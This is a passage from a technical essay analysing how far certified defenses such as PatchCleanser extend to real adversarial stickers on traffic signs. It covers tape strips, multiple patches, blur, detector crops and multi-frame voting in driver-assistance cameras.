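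These figures are probably too optimistic for signs that differ by one digit. The digit in the earlier example was 7 columns wide and 12 rows high in a 32-pixel image, or 7.9 by 13.5 inches on a 36-inch sign. PatchCleanser's masks are always at least as large as the patch, so two masks for a 10-inch patch, one above the other, can cover the whole digit, however many masks the defender's set contains. PatchCleanser therefore can't certify both signs if they differ only in that digit.

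Defenders reply that overestimating the patch size hardly affects clean accuracy, but it does lower certified accuracy. A defender who prepares for 64-pixel patches gets 46.1% certified accuracy even if the attacker's patch is only 32 pixels wide, compared with 62.1% for a correct estimate. Overestimating might also reduce clean accuracy more on traffic signs, where masks sized for a 5.6-inch sticker already cause errors.

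Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, suggest another use for such a defense, as a fail-safe fallback in automated vehicles. They train theirs, BagCert, against patches of different sizes and positions. It is fast enough for this use, certifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 43 seconds. But on ImageNet, according to figures Metzen and Yatsura gave Xiang and colleagues, it has only 45.3% clean accuracy and 22.7% certified accuracy against 2% patches. A fallback that misclassifies more than half of unattacked images would be of little help, although BagCert might do better with fewer classes.

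Xiang and colleagues also warn in their survey that a patch grows in the image as the car approaches. A sticker looks three times as wide from 10 meters as from 30 and covers nine times as many pixels. This is a problem for detectors, which process the full frame. A classifier that receives crops scaled to a fixed size mostly avoids it, because the sign and the sticker grow together.

### Strips of tape and several stickers

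The guarantee covers a sticker only if it fits inside the certified square, whatever its area. A strip of tape 1 inch wide and 12 inches long has less than half the area of a 5.6-inch square but doesn't fit inside it. A square sticker turned 45 degrees fits only if its sides are at most 4 inches.

PatchCleanser can cover other shapes if the defender adds masks for them. Xiang and colleagues demonstrated this against an attacker who can use any upright rectangle covering at most 1% of a 224×224-pixel image, or about 502 pixels. The rectangle could be a 22×22 square or a line 1 pixel high across the whole image.

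Six mask shapes are enough to cover the thousands of possible rectangles. They measure 5×224, 12×83, 23×38, 39×20, 84×12 and 224×5 pixels (height × width). For example, a rectangle between 6 and 12 pixels high fits inside the 12×83 shape, because it can be at most 83 pixels wide (6 × 84 is 504, which exceeds the 502-pixel limit). The other five shapes cover the remaining heights in the same way. The strip of tape measures about 6×75 pixels on this scale, so this larger set of masks covers it.

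For two patches, the defender uses every combination of two masks, at least one of which hides both patches. Certification then requires the correct label under every combination of up to four masks. These are the certified accuracies that Xiang and colleagues measured on 500 random images from each collection:

| What the attacker may use | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 68.2% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
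| Any 1% rectangle | 49.8% | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| One 2% square | 63.2% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Two 1% squares | 45.8% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

On ImageNet, splitting the same area between two patches lowered certified accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. The drop was much smaller on ImageNette, whose ten classes look very different from one another, unlike many types of traffic sign. Xiang and colleagues point out that even with two patches, their defense did better than earlier defenses did against a single square patch.

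Speed limit signs would be especially hard to certify against long strips. For a 5×224 strip and six mask positions from top to bottom, PatchCleanser's formula gives masks 41 pixels high and as wide as the image. Two neighboring masks hide 78 of the 224 rows, and the digits in the earlier example would be only 84 rows high. Thinner masks would leave more of the digits visible, but the defender would need more masks, and the number of pairs grows with the square of that number.

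Several separate stickers are harder still. The next table starts from PatchCleanser's usual 36 masks for 2% patches and counts all distinct combinations.

| Separate patches | Masked images in the first round | Masked images to check for a certificate | Most of the image hidden at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 | 16% |
| 2 | 666 | 66,711 | 33% |
| 3 | 7,806 | 2,391,495 | 49% |
| 4 | 66,711 | 40,999,515 | 65% |

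At 17 milliseconds per prediction, the first round alone would take about 19 minutes for four patches. The classifier also has to recognize a sign with almost two thirds of the image hidden, a problem that faster computers would not solve.

Attackers, however, can easily use several stickers. Eykholt and colleagues fooled their classifiers with a set of black and white stickers. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes attacks that use two plain black or white stickers and don't need a separate design for each sign. The defender could treat a group of stickers as one large patch, but if they are at opposite edges of the sign, that patch is nearly as large as the sign.

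Some unusual shapes are easier to cover. For example, a single ring-shaped mask could hide a thin ring around the edge of a sign. Adding this mask to the usual 36 would raise the number of pairs only from 666 to 703. The classifier would have to recognize the sign with its rim and one other area hidden. But the defender has to think of the shape in advance, and the attacker can choose one that the defender left out.

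### Only the sign's surface

The certificates also cover patches in the background, where a sticker on a sign can't appear. Hingun and colleagues criticize earlier tests for allowing patches anywhere in the image. Excluding impossible positions might be an easy way to get more certificates.

Limiting the guarantee to patches that are entirely on the sign would probably gain little. Suppose a round sign fills a 224-pixel image and the patch is 32 pixels wide. About 70% of the patch's possible positions are entirely on the sign, but PatchCleanser could drop only the four corner masks, which leaves 32 masks and 528 pairs to check instead of 666. Checking would be faster, but few additional signs would get certificates. Saxena and colleagues found that masks over the center cause most of the errors, and those masks have to stay because an attacker can easily put a sticker there.

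Excluding positions is also risky. A sticker can stick out past the sign's edge, and an attacker can fix a small board next to the sign. If the detector's box is slightly off center, a sticker near the sign's edge may end up in a corner of the crop where no remaining mask can hide it. The original guarantee covers all of these cases if the patch is small enough, and avoiding 138 pairs of masks doesn't seem worth losing that coverage.

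### Posters, shadows and light

When a poster covers the whole face of a sign, masking the poster leaves none of the sign visible. The guarantees therefore exclude posters, which Wang and colleagues consider the most practical tool for appearing attacks. A car would need other evidence to reject a poster. In their survey, Xiang and colleagues ask whether a complete driving system might be easier to certify than a camera model, because it could use depth measurements when the camera's certificate fails. Depth could show that a "stop sign" is part of the back of a van, but it would be less useful against a poster on its own board, which has much the same shape as a real sign. A map might help in that case, but not with temporary signs.

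Attacks with light cause a different problem because they can change the whole sign slightly, as the ultraviolet lamp does in the fluorescent-ink attack. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) also lists attacks with laser beams, shadows and colored film. A narrow beam with sharp edges could count as a strip-shaped patch, which masks for strips might cover. A shadow over half the sign would need a mask of the same size.

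*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack in which a dotted sticker is placed on the camera and the sign is left untouched. The dots can affect every picture the camera takes. The attacker needs access to the car, so the threat to passing traffic is smaller than from a sticker on a sign, but a patch certificate for the sign does not cover the camera attack.

A defender could try to prove both that the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks and that it keeps that label under any small change to the pixels that remain visible. PatchCleanser proves only the first. Randomized smoothing could provide a statistical guarantee for the second, but it would need many noisy copies of each of the 666 masked images.

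### Blurred edges

Even an ordinary sticker breaks the rule that pixels outside the patch must not change, because lens blur and the car's motion mix light from the sticker into neighboring pixels. If this blurring affects one extra pixel on each side, the certificate covers a sticker two pixels narrower than the certified patch. When a 36-inch sign is 40 pixels wide in the camera image, each pixel represents 0.9 inches, so a certificate for a 5.6-inch patch covers a sticker of only 3.8 inches. When the sign is 200 pixels wide, the difference is less than half an inch.

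Scaling the crop to the classifier's input size can spread the patch further. Xiang and colleagues enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels with bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from a 4×4 block of old ones. A 5-pixel patch would be 35 pixels wide after simple enlargement, but bicubic interpolation can spread its effect across 55 pixels. A certificate for a 35-pixel patch in the enlarged image therefore doesn't cover every 5-pixel patch in the original.

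The defender can easily solve this second problem by applying the masks before enlarging the image. The masks then remove the patch before it can spread, and the enlargement counts as part of the classifier in the proof. This doesn't help with lens blur, which occurs before the camera records any pixels, so for blur the defender has to allow for a larger patch.

A little blur probably matters less in practice than in the proof. Once a mask hides most of the sticker, the photograph looks almost the same as a clean one, and a good classifier will usually give the same answer. Attackers also have little control over what the blur looks like. But faint changes can fool neural networks, so finding out how often the blur matters requires testing.

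A simple experiment could test whether the guarantees cover real stickers. Researchers would photograph signs from a fixed position with and without a sticker, and select the pairs in which the clean photograph has a certificate. If the sticker was small enough for the certificate to cover and PatchCleanser still misread the photograph with the sticker, something outside the sticker must have changed. Hingun and colleagues took 44 such pairs of photographs to check how realistically REAP draws patches, so the method is practical. Saxena and colleagues leave physical stickers to future work, and D'Urso and colleagues did not test a defense.

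The recent physical test by Zheng and colleagues evaluated empirical defenses on pictures of people. They printed 30 types of patches and took 540 frames from 3, 6 and 9 meters under five levels of light. Most defenses that did well on digital images also did well on the photographs. PAD was an exception because it often mistook people for patches. The defenses did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on, with average precision 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. A driver-assistance camera sees a distant roadside sign at roughly that angle.

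### When the detector moves the crop

An attack that moves the detector's box can also make the patch too large for the classifier's certificate. Suppose a 5.6-inch sticker makes the detector draw a box around only a quarter of a 36-inch sign, half its width and half its height. If the sticker is inside the box, it covers almost 10% of the crop, four times the share the certificate allows. The crop may also leave out part of the sign's symbol.

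A larger crop would make the classifier less sensitive to small errors in the box. The sticker would take up a smaller share of the crop, but so would the symbol, and masks of the same size would hide more of it.

### From one photograph to a whole approach

A car sees each sign many times as it approaches, so a certified accuracy of 60% per image does not by itself determine how often the car's final answer is guaranteed to be correct. Suppose a car classifies five frames of the same sign, each with a 60% chance of having a certificate. The table shows how often the final answer would be guaranteed correct under three rules for combining the frames. One column assumes the frames are independent, and the other assumes that either all five have certificates or none do.

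| Frames that must have certificates | Independent frames | All or none |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 8% | 60% |
| At least three | 68% | 60% |
| At least one | 99% | 60% |

The first rule applies if a single wrong reading can cause harm, as it could in a car that stores any sign it detects. The production cars that Wang and colleagues tested do this. The second rule applies if the car takes a majority vote. The third is enough only if the car can tell which frame to trust, which requires a defense such as MRCert by Zhou and colleagues instead of PatchCleanser.

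Real approaches are probably closer to the right-hand column, because failure depends heavily on the type of sign, as Saxena and colleagues found with speed limit signs. More frames of the same sign don't help much if the masks hide its digits in every frame.

Computing time also limits how many frames the defense can process. At 672 milliseconds per image, PatchCleanser could process about four frames while a car drives the last 30 meters to a sign at 25 mph. An attack that triggers the second round could leave time for only one frame. The car would also have to ignore the undefended frames in between.

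Robustness can be proved for video, but this is difficult even for attacks other than patches. *Smooth-Reduce* (2022) describes certificates that combine predictions from overlapping sections of a video. They cover faint changes to the whole image but not patches, and adding the necessary noise often led to "catastrophic decreases in accuracy".

PatchCleanser's certificates hold even if the attacker uses a different patch in every frame, but a real sticker keeps the same pattern and position on the sign. Yuan and Zhang test attacks under this condition by keeping one patch fixed while the view changes. If three of five frames have certificates, a majority vote is safe whatever the sticker looks like. A proof that took into account that the sticker stays the same across frames might need fewer certificates.

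Jacob and colleagues use similar reasoning for several objects in one photograph, since a single patch can be in only one place. To apply this to video, suppose only two of five frames have certificates. Of the other three, two are vulnerable only to a sticker near the top of the sign, and one only to a sticker near the bottom. One small sticker can then cause at most two errors, so the majority is still correct. The proof would have to match positions on the sign across frames, and it would fail if all three uncertified frames were vulnerable in the same place, which on a speed limit sign would probably be the digits.
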